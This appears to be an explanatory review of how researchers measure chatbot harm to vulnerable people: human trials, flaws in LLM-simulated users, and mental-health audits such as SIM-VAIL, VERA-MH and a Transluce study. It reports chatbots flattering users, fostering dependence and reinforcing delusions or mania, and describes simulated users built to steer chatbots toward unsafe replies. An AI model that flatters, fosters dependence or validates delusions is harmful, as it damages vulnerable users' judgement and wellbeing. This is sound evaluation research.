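Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed how a chatbot behaved by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, or subtracting it. Adding the pattern made the model act warmer and more relationship-seeking, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session.

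In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After four weeks, those versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, whereas a single session had no clear effect a month later. A simulated user that reacts to one reply would miss these changes, even if it predicted the immediate reaction perfectly.

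Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial estimated the average effect precisely, but it was much less precise for small groups. If the model had lowered the emotional health of one participant in ten by 0.2 standard deviations and had not affected anyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.02. By the formula above, the difference would have had to be about 0.24 for the trial to detect such a group with 80% power, even if the researchers had known which trait to look for.

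The researchers did look for one worrying pattern, in which people became sadder about their conversations ending while liking the model less. They treat this as a sign of dependency, and about 23% of participants showed it. The pattern was about 9 percentage points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model than among people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra case for every 11 people. It isn't a diagnosis, because it depends on the direction of each person's trend, which may be slight. The 9-point difference is also a net change, so it doesn't show which people the model affected, or whether it moved some into the pattern and others out of it.

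### Flattery and its victims

The most thorough search for susceptible groups is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people read a made-up dispute and an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot raised people's belief that they had been right by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points. The comparison chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as unjustified, so these figures compare flattery with polite criticism. The effect might be smaller when compared with a neutral reply.

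The researchers then tested whether the effects varied with age, gender, race, personality, use of AI and attitudes to AI. Before correction for multiple tests, twelve interactions were significant at the 5% level. The corrected values imply about 260 tests across the two experiments, so chance alone would produce about 13 significant results. Only one interaction remained significant after correction: people with positive attitudes to AI became more convinced that they were right after reading flattery. That interaction was not significant in the live conversations.

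Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible to flattery, not only vulnerable people. Their average effects show that flattery works on ordinary adults, but not that it works equally on everyone. The confidence interval for willingness to repair implies that, in the live experiment, the effect had to differ by about 0.76 points between two halves of the sample to be detected with 80% power. That difference is larger than the average effect. If flattery lowered willingness by 0.87 points among women and 0.11 among men, the experiment would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

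*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) adds a control group to its comparison of ordinary and more sycophantic chats. One estimate, of how the more sycophantic chats affected the confidence of people with a particular initial leaning, was −0.054 (standard error 0.029), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even less is reported on deliberate persuasion by companion-like models. Kirk and colleagues had their models discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with participants, but left those results for another paper.

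### Compared with what?

Other trials do compare using a chatbot with not using one, and their average effects conflict. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, loneliness fell faster among students assigned the wellbeing app Flourish than among those without it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of Replika, a companion chatbot, with word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people benefit from going without AI.

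The comparison activity may explain part of this. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did and about as much as a human stranger did. It also notes that participants in a trial of daily texting had briefly met their human partners in person, which may have given those partners an advantage.

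Of these trials, the Flourish trial comes closest to testing who benefits or suffers most. It found no significant variation in the effects by demographics or baseline mental health after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is useful evidence about an app designed to help students, but the people harmed most by a general chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous answers might not resemble those who benefit least from Flourish.

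### Lonely people and heavy users

Claims that chatbots are worst for lonely people come mostly from observational studies. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 people for a year. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and people who increased their use later tended to feel worse. Measuring people repeatedly helps show which change came first. But something the researchers didn't measure, such as a slow falling-out with friends, could still cause both changes, and PsyPost notes that the design can't firmly establish cause.

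*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI) reports a correlation between intense chatbot use and poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, strongest among those who mainly wanted companionship. Chatbots may harm these people more than others, but the same pattern could arise if chatbots harmed nobody. People with few friends may turn to a chatbot when they feel low, while people with many friends may call a friend instead. Heavy use would then accompany low wellbeing only among people with few friends.

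These studies are still a good guide to which groups a trial should recruit, but they can't serve as the human benchmark for a simulation. A model could reproduce the correlation exactly by predicting who uses chatbots and when, without predicting how chatbots affect them.

### The people no trial can randomise

Ethical limits keep the most dangerous combinations of person and output out of trials. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefings and a button to stop a conversation and report harm. They caution that their results from the general population may not apply to vulnerable users.

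Human experiments therefore show low variation partly because of which experiments researchers can run. Samples of the general population also contain few people in crisis. If 1% of the 2,028 people in the four-week British trial had been in crisis, that would have been about 20 people spread over five versions of the model.

A trial could instead assign some people to a safer chatbot, or to none, and leave the rest with the product they already use. Nobody would receive anything worse than usual, and comparing the groups would still measure the harm done by the ordinary product. Even this trial would be difficult to run with people in crisis, because some may depend on the chatbot they would lose, and researchers who see a participant in danger have to intervene, which changes the outcome being measured.

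## Why simulated groups come out too alike or too different

Errors in simulated groups are easier to see in opinion surveys than in experiments, because a difference between two groups' answers is easier to measure than a difference in an experiment's effects on them. Researchers who compared simulated answers with real surveys found two opposite errors. In one, the members of a group answer almost identically and the groups barely differ from each other. In the other, the model relies mainly on the group label in the persona prompt, and the groups differ far more than real ones do.

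*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographics of real participants in two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The gaps between simulated groups were two to four times too large. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found gaps that were too small. It gave models a real respondent's demographics and eight of that person's earlier answers, then looked at pairs of groups that clearly differ in real life. The typical simulated gap was about a fifth of the human one.

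The earlier answers included in the second study's prompts may explain some of this disagreement, but the choice of comparisons may explain more. A model that put a 10-point gap between any two groups would exaggerate a real gap of 2 points fivefold and shrink a real gap of 40 points to a quarter. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only real gaps of at least 5 points, which makes shrinkage easier to find.

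Other results suggest that the same model can make both errors. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of its own survey panel. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, but also portrayed some answers as nearly universal, which leaves little room for groups to differ on those questions.

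### Spread within groups and gaps between them

One way to measure how much a group label matters is the share of the variation in answers that it explains:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Among Americans, political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, it explained up to about 67%.

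Suppose two equal-sized groups have averages a distance Δ apart and a standard deviation of σ within each group. The variance between groups is then Δ²/4. If that is 1.5% of the total variance, the averages are about 0.25σ apart. If it is 67%, they are about 2.85σ apart, more than 11 times as far. A model could produce the larger share by pushing the groups about 11 times further apart, by keeping the gap correct but shrinking the spread within each group to about an eleventh of its real size, or by doing some of both.

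Simulated conservatives can therefore be too similar to one another and too different from liberals at the same time. Anthis and colleagues describe this as high diversity across groups and low diversity within them. The share explained doesn't show how much comes from similarity within groups and how much from gaps between them, but Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly, so exaggerated gaps account for at least part of their result.

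*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that supporters and critics of simulated respondents both measure how far the answers deviate from human ones but don't explain why they deviate in the way they do. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### When the most likely answer crowds out the rest

Suppose a model always gives the answer most members of a group would give. The table shows what happens if researchers ask two groups, with and without first showing them a chatbot's reply, whether they would seek help from a person.

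| | Without the reply | With the reply | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, real people | 55% | 45% | −10 |
| Group A, simulated | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| Group B, real people | 95% | 55% | −40 |
| Group B, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Without the reply, the real groups are 40 points apart and the simulated groups are identical. With it, the real groups are 10 points apart and the simulated groups are complete opposites. Both errors come from always choosing each group's most common answer. This also reverses the ranking of harm, because the reply harms B four times as much as A, while the simulation shows harm only to A. Most simulations draw answers at random according to the model's probabilities, so the distortion is usually milder, but it arises in the same way whenever a model is too confident in the most common answer.

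Simulated answers usually vary too little. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than those of the people they simulated on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the latest results from Park and colleagues, twins given only demographic details had 70% of the human spread on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, while twins given interviews and survey answers had 87%.

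Anthis and colleagues describe an extreme case from a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20. Players receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. The models that Gao and colleagues tested almost always chose 19 or 20.

A simulation can score well on the usual measure of accuracy even if it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues' demographic twins matched 60.4% of people's survey answers, but giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. In the economic games, the two fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer, yet they had smaller errors than any of the prompted twins. A developer who chose the simulation with the lowest error would therefore have chosen one with almost no differences between people.

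It is less certain why models do this. In *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) blame the initial training on text, which they say rewards the most probable response. That explanation is doubtful, because the training penalty is smallest when a model's probabilities match real frequencies. If 45% of similar people disagree, the model does best by giving disagreement a probability of 45%. Their second explanation is more plausible. Human raters may push a model towards moderate, safe answers when they reward replies they consider good.

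Training a model as an assistant may cause compression, but this remains a conjecture. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, showed little compression with demographic prompts, unlike Claude Opus 5.5. Both models are assistants, so assistant training can't be the whole cause.

### Answering from the label

The best-tested mechanism is the model's reliance on the group label. In a randomized experiment on the models, Wang, Shan and Ku kept each respondent's eight earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the person's demographic record with that of a randomly chosen respondent. A prompt might combine a devout Catholic's answers with an atheist's record. They then grouped the simulated answers twice, once by the respondents' real demographics and once by the records in the prompts. The differences between groups appeared mainly in the second grouping, so they came more from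 the label than from the person.

Checking whether simulated Republicans and Democrats differ in the expected direction is a common validation test, but it misses the problem because a model that uses only the party label can pass.

Peng and colleagues found a similar reliance on demographics with much longer prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions differed by 0.132 on average from twins given only 14 demographic facts, and by 0.252 from the people they were meant to copy. This comparison may slightly overstate the reliance, since two simulations by one model share its tendencies, while a person's answers vary from day to day. But the longer prompts barely improved accuracy, from 0.746 with demographics alone to 0.748 with the full record.

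A label can also make a model draw on the wrong text, so that it sounds more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group's own members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), which compared models' in-character answers with people's answers about their own group and with outsiders' imitations of that group. According to Qin and colleagues, the comparison covered 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models, and misportrayal was a particular problem for groups such as non-binary people and people with disabilities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than people's on four measures of diversity.

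The resemblance to outsiders has been measured, but the explanation that it comes from the training text is an inference. People seldom state their demographics before giving an opinion, so the phrase "a disabled woman" may appear more often in writing about disabled women than in writing by them. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that a prompt naming a race or gender may steer a model towards blog posts about race or gender.

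If this is right, clinical labels could be especially misleading. Much writing about mania comes from clinicians and relatives, who notice reckless spending and sleepless nights. But a person in a manic episode may feel wonderful and enjoy a chatbot's encouragement of a reckless plan. A simulated user based on those outside accounts might show distress at a reply that a real one would welcome, and so report the wrong kind of harm.

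### Opinions that follow ideology too closely

Simulated people are also too consistent. Many real conservatives hold some liberal opinions, and knowing someone's view on taxes reveals little about their view on sex education. Park and colleagues measured this and several other distortions:

| Measure | Twins with demographics | Twins with interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
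| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

An attitude that has a correlation of 0.26 with ideology shares about 7% of its variation with ideology. At a correlation of 0.57, it shares 32%. A simulation with the higher correlation might show liberals and conservatives divided over a reply about vaccines only because it shows them divided over almost everything.

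The error was in how consistent each demographic twin's opinions were with one another, rather than in political bias. The twins leaned towards liberal answers by only 0.03 standard deviations, so their average politics were about right.

The demographic prompts stated each person's ideology, and a model given little else may infer the rest from it. The improvement with interviews fits that explanation, because they leave less to infer. But the twins with interviews and surveys still had a correlation of 0.38, well above the 0.26 for humans.

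The inflated effects in the last row are the ones described earlier, and narrow spread accounts for only part of them.

### Simulated people who know too much

Peng and colleagues call another distortion hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge, even though each prompt included the person's own scores on cognitive tests. The twins also lacked some well-known human quirks, such as preferring the middle option of three. They showed no tendency to stick with a preselected option in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment, which the researchers suspect the model had read about.

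Simulated users who recognise dangers that real users would miss may be the most serious distortion for harm research, because they lack the vulnerability that researchers want to measure. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, and 10% of adults and 40% of teenagers would believe it. If every simulated user recognises the dose as dangerous, belief is near zero in both groups, and the simulation misses the real gap of 30 percentage points.

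The twins were also more comfortable with technology than people were. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Simulated users with that outlook might complain too little about an AI system's behaviour.

Assistant training is an obvious possible cause. Anthis and colleagues argue that it makes models positive and subservient in ways that typical people are not, so efforts to make a model helpful can make it a worse simulator. Peng and colleagues don't settle what causes the twins' ideological biases, which could come from the training text, human feedback or the standing instructions a company gives its model.

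In Park and colleagues' economic games, people's simulated twins leaned too far towards maximising their own earnings. The lean was as strong when the twins were based on interviews and surveys as when they were based on demographics alone. Fine-tuning on human choices removed it but made the simulated players contribute too much to others.

### What the errors do to a harm ranking

When simulated groups are too alike, a harmful reply seems to affect them all equally, so a developer sees no reason to protect any particular group. A developer can also miss harm when the simulated members of a group are too alike, because the simulation can get the group's average right and still include nobody who is seriously hurt.

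An exaggerated label can have two effects. If the label determines the persona's answer, a depressed persona might report a wellbeing of 30 whatever the chatbot replies. The group then looks much worse off than others, but the simulated treatment effect is zero. If the label instead determines the persona's reaction, the same persona might report a large drop in wellbeing after any unkind word, because the model treats depressed people as fragile. The ranking then reflects each group's reputation for fragility, so a group without that reputation, such as recently divorced men, could rank as the least harmed even if the reply affects them badly.

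As the earlier arithmetic showed, exaggeration doesn't change a ranking if it multiplies every group's effect by the same amount. The survey results give little reason to expect that. Chen and colleagues had the models choose which group a company should target, which is similar to choosing which group to protect but is based on opinions instead of effects. The models chose the wrong group in half of the American cases and up to 72% of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, they also produced divisions that don't exist among real people.

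Ratto found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. For those surveys, using the average would have given a developer smaller errors, but no way to rank the groups.

Simulations are also less accurate for some groups than for others. Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues likewise found twins more accurate for people with more education and income. Some of this difference may come from the people being simulated, since some education groups in Park and colleagues' sample repeated their own answers more consistently than others. When the prompt included interviews and surveys, the twins' accuracy varied by education no more than people's own consistency did.

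Lower accuracy for a group doesn't show the direction of the error. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes work by Boelaert and colleagues on "machine bias", in which the groups that models favour vary arbitrarily by model and topic. A developer therefore can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, such as always raising the predicted harm to poorer users. Running several models would expose some errors, because two models that rank the same groups differently can't both be right. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text.

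*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares simulated and real media habits, such as the use of YouTube. For a typical habit, Gemini's errors for the group it overestimated most and the group it underestimated most were nearly 50 percentage points apart, enough to reverse a comparison between groups. Part of the error for teenagers arose because every simulated teenager was 19, while the teenagers in the survey were aged 10 to 19. Comparing the simulations with real 19-year-olds reduced Gemini's average error for teenagers from 22.7 points to 12.6. A developer who tests a chatbot on simulated "teenagers" could make the same mistake and leave out the youngest users.

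All of these are errors in answers, and they can cancel out when a treatment effect is calculated. But in Park and colleagues' experiments, prompting with demographics also exaggerated the differences between subgroups, and fine-tuning on demographics almost erased them.

### Giving the model more, or better, information

A larger model doesn't solve the problem. The most capable models Chen and colleagues tested produced stereotypes at least as strong as the smallest model's, and Wang, Shan and Ku found that flattening persisted in larger models.

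Detailed self-reports help more. Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt closed between 46% and 64% of the gap between people and twins given only demographics on seven of Park and colleagues' eight distortion measures. The twins also became less generic. With only demographics, they agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time. The twins were still poor at predicting which group would react more strongly to an experiment.

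Such detail puts privacy at risk. In Wang, Shan and Ku's Pew sample, four demographic facts were enough to single out 0.1% of respondents and eight survey answers were enough for 18%, but the two together singled out 90%. A twin of someone with a psychiatric diagnosis would need that person's most sensitive information, in a form that could identify them.

Describing simulated people in more detail doesn't always help. Qin and colleagues tested audience segmentation, a marketing and communication research technique that sorts people by values, beliefs and habits as well as demographics. Using American opinions on climate change, they compared six sets of traits for describing simulated people to the models Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Adding a moderate number of traits could help, but adding more did not reliably do so and sometimes distorted the relationships between groups. Short sets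 often did as well as long ones or better.

How the researchers chose the traits also mattered. Choosing traits that were good predictors in the data best preserved the differences between groups, while taking traits from an existing survey instrument best preserved the overall spread of answers. A harm ranking depends on differences between groups, so the data-driven choice looks more useful. However, it requires human data on the outcome, and both models' answers still varied too little. A description such as "isolated, and uses the chatbot every night" might work better than "male, 34, Midwest", but we can't learn from climate opinions which traits matter for harm.

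Another approach is to fine-tune a model on past experiments, which shows it how varied people's answers are. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters brought its answers in entirely new studies 26% closer to the human distribution, and made them 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The gain was 71% when the model had already learned from other conditions of the same study. Fine-tuning therefore helps a developer who tests variations on a message people have already seen more than one who tests a new kind of harm.

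Fine-tuning also reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by 10.6%. This is a modest change that would shrink a 10-point gap to about 9 points.

Choosing a fine-tuning method involves a trade-off between accuracy and variety. Kolluri and colleagues got the most realistic distributions by training the model to reproduce each person's answer, but the most accurate individual predictions came from a contrastive method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. To teach the model about demographics, they paired people who had answered the same question differently. Leaving out pairs who agreed could teach a model that demographics matter more than they do, although the study did not report this effect.

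Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that lack of diversity, bias and excessive agreeableness are tractable problems, and so are two deeper ones, reaching human-looking answers by non-human means and failing in unfamiliar situations. They mainly argue that most researchers have used only a small fraction of the available methods. Developers could prompt with interviews, add variation to a model's internal activity, reduce the influence of assistant training, or ask the model to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing those people. Park and colleagues' later results support the use of interviews, since interviews and surveys removed about half of most distortions.

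For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Looking for groups that a chatbot might harm is exploratory, and a false positive leads only to an extra follow-up study. Flattening causes false negatives, which are harder to catch because a developer has no reason to follow up on a group that looks unharmed.

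## What harm evaluations with simulated vulnerable users measure

Most tests of chatbots on simulated vulnerable users grade the chatbot's replies, not the simulated person's reaction. Even with flawless simulated users, such a test would show what the chatbot says to a type of person, but not what happens to that person afterwards.

### One audit from start to finish

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* describes an audit called SIM-VAIL, which researchers from University College London, Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Other evaluations follow much the same steps.

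Three psychiatrists wrote 30 simulated users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities and six aims. The vulnerabilities they chose were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The users' aims were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, give permission for something risky, offer reassurance, form a close bond with them, help them play down their symptoms, or admire an extreme state of mind.

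Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played each user. It was told to steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply without asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

Two LLM judges scored the results from 1 to 10 on 39 criteria, 13 of them related to mental health. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged single exchanges. Most of the findings are based on one criterion, "concerning behavior", where 10 means clearly harmful.

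To check the judge that scored single exchanges, the researchers had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges without being told which chatbot or profile each involved. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. Individual doctors' ratings are noisy, and correcting for that noise gives the judge a correlation with the average doctor of about 0.49 / √0.41, or 0.77. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, though, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team also scored a third of the full conversations and agreed fairly well with the judge (0.73, where 1 is perfect).

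Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and their scores rose fastest as the conversation went on. Users with depression or insecure attachment ranked in the middle, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder ranked last. A simulated mentally healthy adult with the same six aims drew less concerning replies than the vulnerable users.

This procedure didn't measure how any person felt or behaved afterwards. The closest it came to measuring an effect was in an analysis done for a reviewer at the journal. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), the reviewer objects that rising scores alone don't show that the chatbot and the user make each other escalate. In response, the researchers took each conversation that had a seriously concerning reply, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68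 points lower than in the unaltered conversation, and its fifth scored 0.42 points lower. This is a real treatment effect on the chatbot, not on a person. The simulated users also pushed slightly less hard after the safer reply, by 0.12 points, but the researchers cautioned that this is hard to interpret because the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing.

An evaluator could instead have the simulated user fill in a depression questionnaire before and after the conversation. The change in score would be a prediction of the conversation's effect on a person, with all the problems that such predictions have in experiments. Instructing the simulated user to provoke the chatbot would add another problem.

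### From scores to a ranking of groups

The audit supports the claim that these chatbots, in these conversations, gave more concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis than to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It doesn't show that chatbots harm people with psychosis most, or even that people with psychosis receive the most harmful replies.

How often a group receives harmful replies depends partly on what its members talk about. If c is a type of conversation, then

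exposure of g = Σ_c P(c | g) × P(harmful reply | c, g)

An audit estimates the second factor for the types of conversation its designers chose. The first factor, how often members of the group have such conversations, has to come from data on real use. SIM-VAIL's averages weight all six aims equally, which is sensible for finding failures but doesn't describe any actual population.

Suppose a chatbot replies harmfully to group A in 60% of conversations where the user wants admiration and 10% of those where the user wants reassurance. For group B, the figures are 40% and 20%. If both aims are weighted equally, the average harm rate is 35% for A and 30% for B. But if 90% of A's real conversations are about reassurance and the rest are about admiration, A's rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. That is half of B's rate if B's real conversations are evenly split. In the real audit, the user's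 aim also changed the scores a lot. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually got safe replies, except when they sought a close bond with the chatbot or help with a risky plan.

The simulated users were also trying to make the chatbot fail, which most real users are not. The researchers describe their result as a minimum estimate of the risk, since 30 profiles can't cover every way an illness shows itself. That is fair for the range of failures, but failures could well be less frequent among people who aren't trying to cause them.

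The score also reflects the user's condition, not just exposure, because the judge can infer much about that condition from the user's messages. "Trust your instincts" is ordinary advice for a nervous job applicant but dangerous for someone who thinks the neighbours are poisoning him, and a good judge would score it worse in the second case. The healthy control users may have had better scores because the chatbots gave them better replies, or because the judge rated similar replies as less dangerous for them. Scoring each reply with and without the user's profile, as Kempermann and colleagues did, would help to separate these two explanations.

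The scores also cover different kinds of harm. Conversations with manic and psychotic users tended to involve stigma and open harm to others, while those with depressed, obsessive or insecurely attached users tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance. A chatbot might score 6 both for helping someone plan a reckless purchase and for making a lonely person dependent on it, but the scale doesn't guarantee that the two people are harmed equally.

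Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because all nine were tested with the same user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. But the scores also depend on which models run the test. When the researchers had GPT-5 both play the user and judge the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. In another check, leading models judged their own replies more leniently than other models judged them.

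*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* presents SIM-VAIL as a tool for comparing models, not for predicting what will happen to individual users. The researchers also rule out conclusions about sex or gender, which the profiles were not meant to represent.

### Personas that don't match their labels

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test by Belli and colleagues, doesn't break down its published results by type of user. For each of five requirements, such as guiding the user to human care, it reports the share of conversations in which the chatbot followed best practice, fell short with little potential for harm, or had high potential for harm. A developer can conclude from these results that one chatbot follows the clinicians' rubric more often than another in conversations with the test's 100 personas.

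The same transcripts would let a developer compare the personas at high and low risk of suicide, but not precisely. Each group has 30 personas with two conversations each, or 60 conversations in total. If a chatbot had high potential for harm in 50% of the high-risk group's conversations and 40% of the low-risk group's, the standard error of that 10-point gap would be about 9 points. It would be larger still if a persona's two conversations tended to have similar results.

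Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot costs about $220, so running more conversations is cheap. But repeating the same 30 personas only makes the results for those personas more precise. To learn about people at high risk, the developer needs more personas and some evidence that the personas resemble those people.

The team drew traits such as age, isolation and financial stress independently, so a gap in harm between older and younger personas is unlikely to arise just because the older ones are lonelier. But such traits often go together in real populations, so the average harm to older personas isn't an estimate of the average harm to older people.

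*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports a check of an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the LLM judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. The judge is therefore a good substitute for clinicians using the same rubric, although the four models tried as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

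The personas did less well. The clinicians also rated each simulated user's suicide risk, and how openly the user talked about it, from the conversation alone. Their risk ratings matched the persona prompt 71.6% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they rated the risk lower than the prompt specified. Their openness ratings matched the prompt only 36.5% of the time. With three levels of openness, random labels would have matched about a third of the time if the prompts were spread evenly across the levels. Most mismatches were only one level apart, as they would be with random labels.

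This mismatch could hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot overlooks 60% of users who conceal their suicidal thoughts and 10% of those who state them. If the labels are close to random, the "low disclosure" and "high disclosure" personas contain much the same mixture of people, and the test will show the chatbot treating both groups alike. Bentley says the mismatch reduces confidence in the benchmark, because concealed risk is the hardest kind to detect. The team has since given simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to make them less repetitive. None of the ten personas in the check was under 18.

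Belli and colleagues warn that simulated users may reinforce stereotypes, especially when a persona combines several identities. They also give limited weight to clinicians' ratings of realism, because clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. To reduce stereotyping, the team left race out of the personas and names out of the prompts. This is reasonable, but it means the test can't detect whether a chatbot responds worse to suicidal users of one race. The personas also mainly reflect American lives and values, and the test runs only in English.

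### Fifty thousand conversations about crises

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation on August 31, 2026. Its 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. LLM judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

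Transluce also had better information about real users than most evaluators do. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, and has released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Data like these could help estimate how often people have each type of conversation. Estimating this for each group would be harder, because a company seldom knows which of its users have psychosis.

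In Transluce's main result, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. It could use the same user profiles with different models, so a gap this large is unlikely to come from quirks of the simulated users.

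These percentages aren't rates among real people, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases. They also don't rank the three conditions by harm. Suicidal users could be the group harmed most even if harmful replies were much rarer in conversations about suicide than in those about delusions, because a single reply that helps someone carry out a plan can be fatal.

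Transluce also compared the interface for software developers, which most evaluators test, with the apps that most people use. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This helps in interpreting results from SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH, which test only the developer interface. The comparison excludes the oldest models because companies had already removed them from the apps.

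AI companies publish similar figures about their own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers a wider range of conversations, including those about everyday stress and difficult relationships. Both measure what ChatGPT or another model writes.

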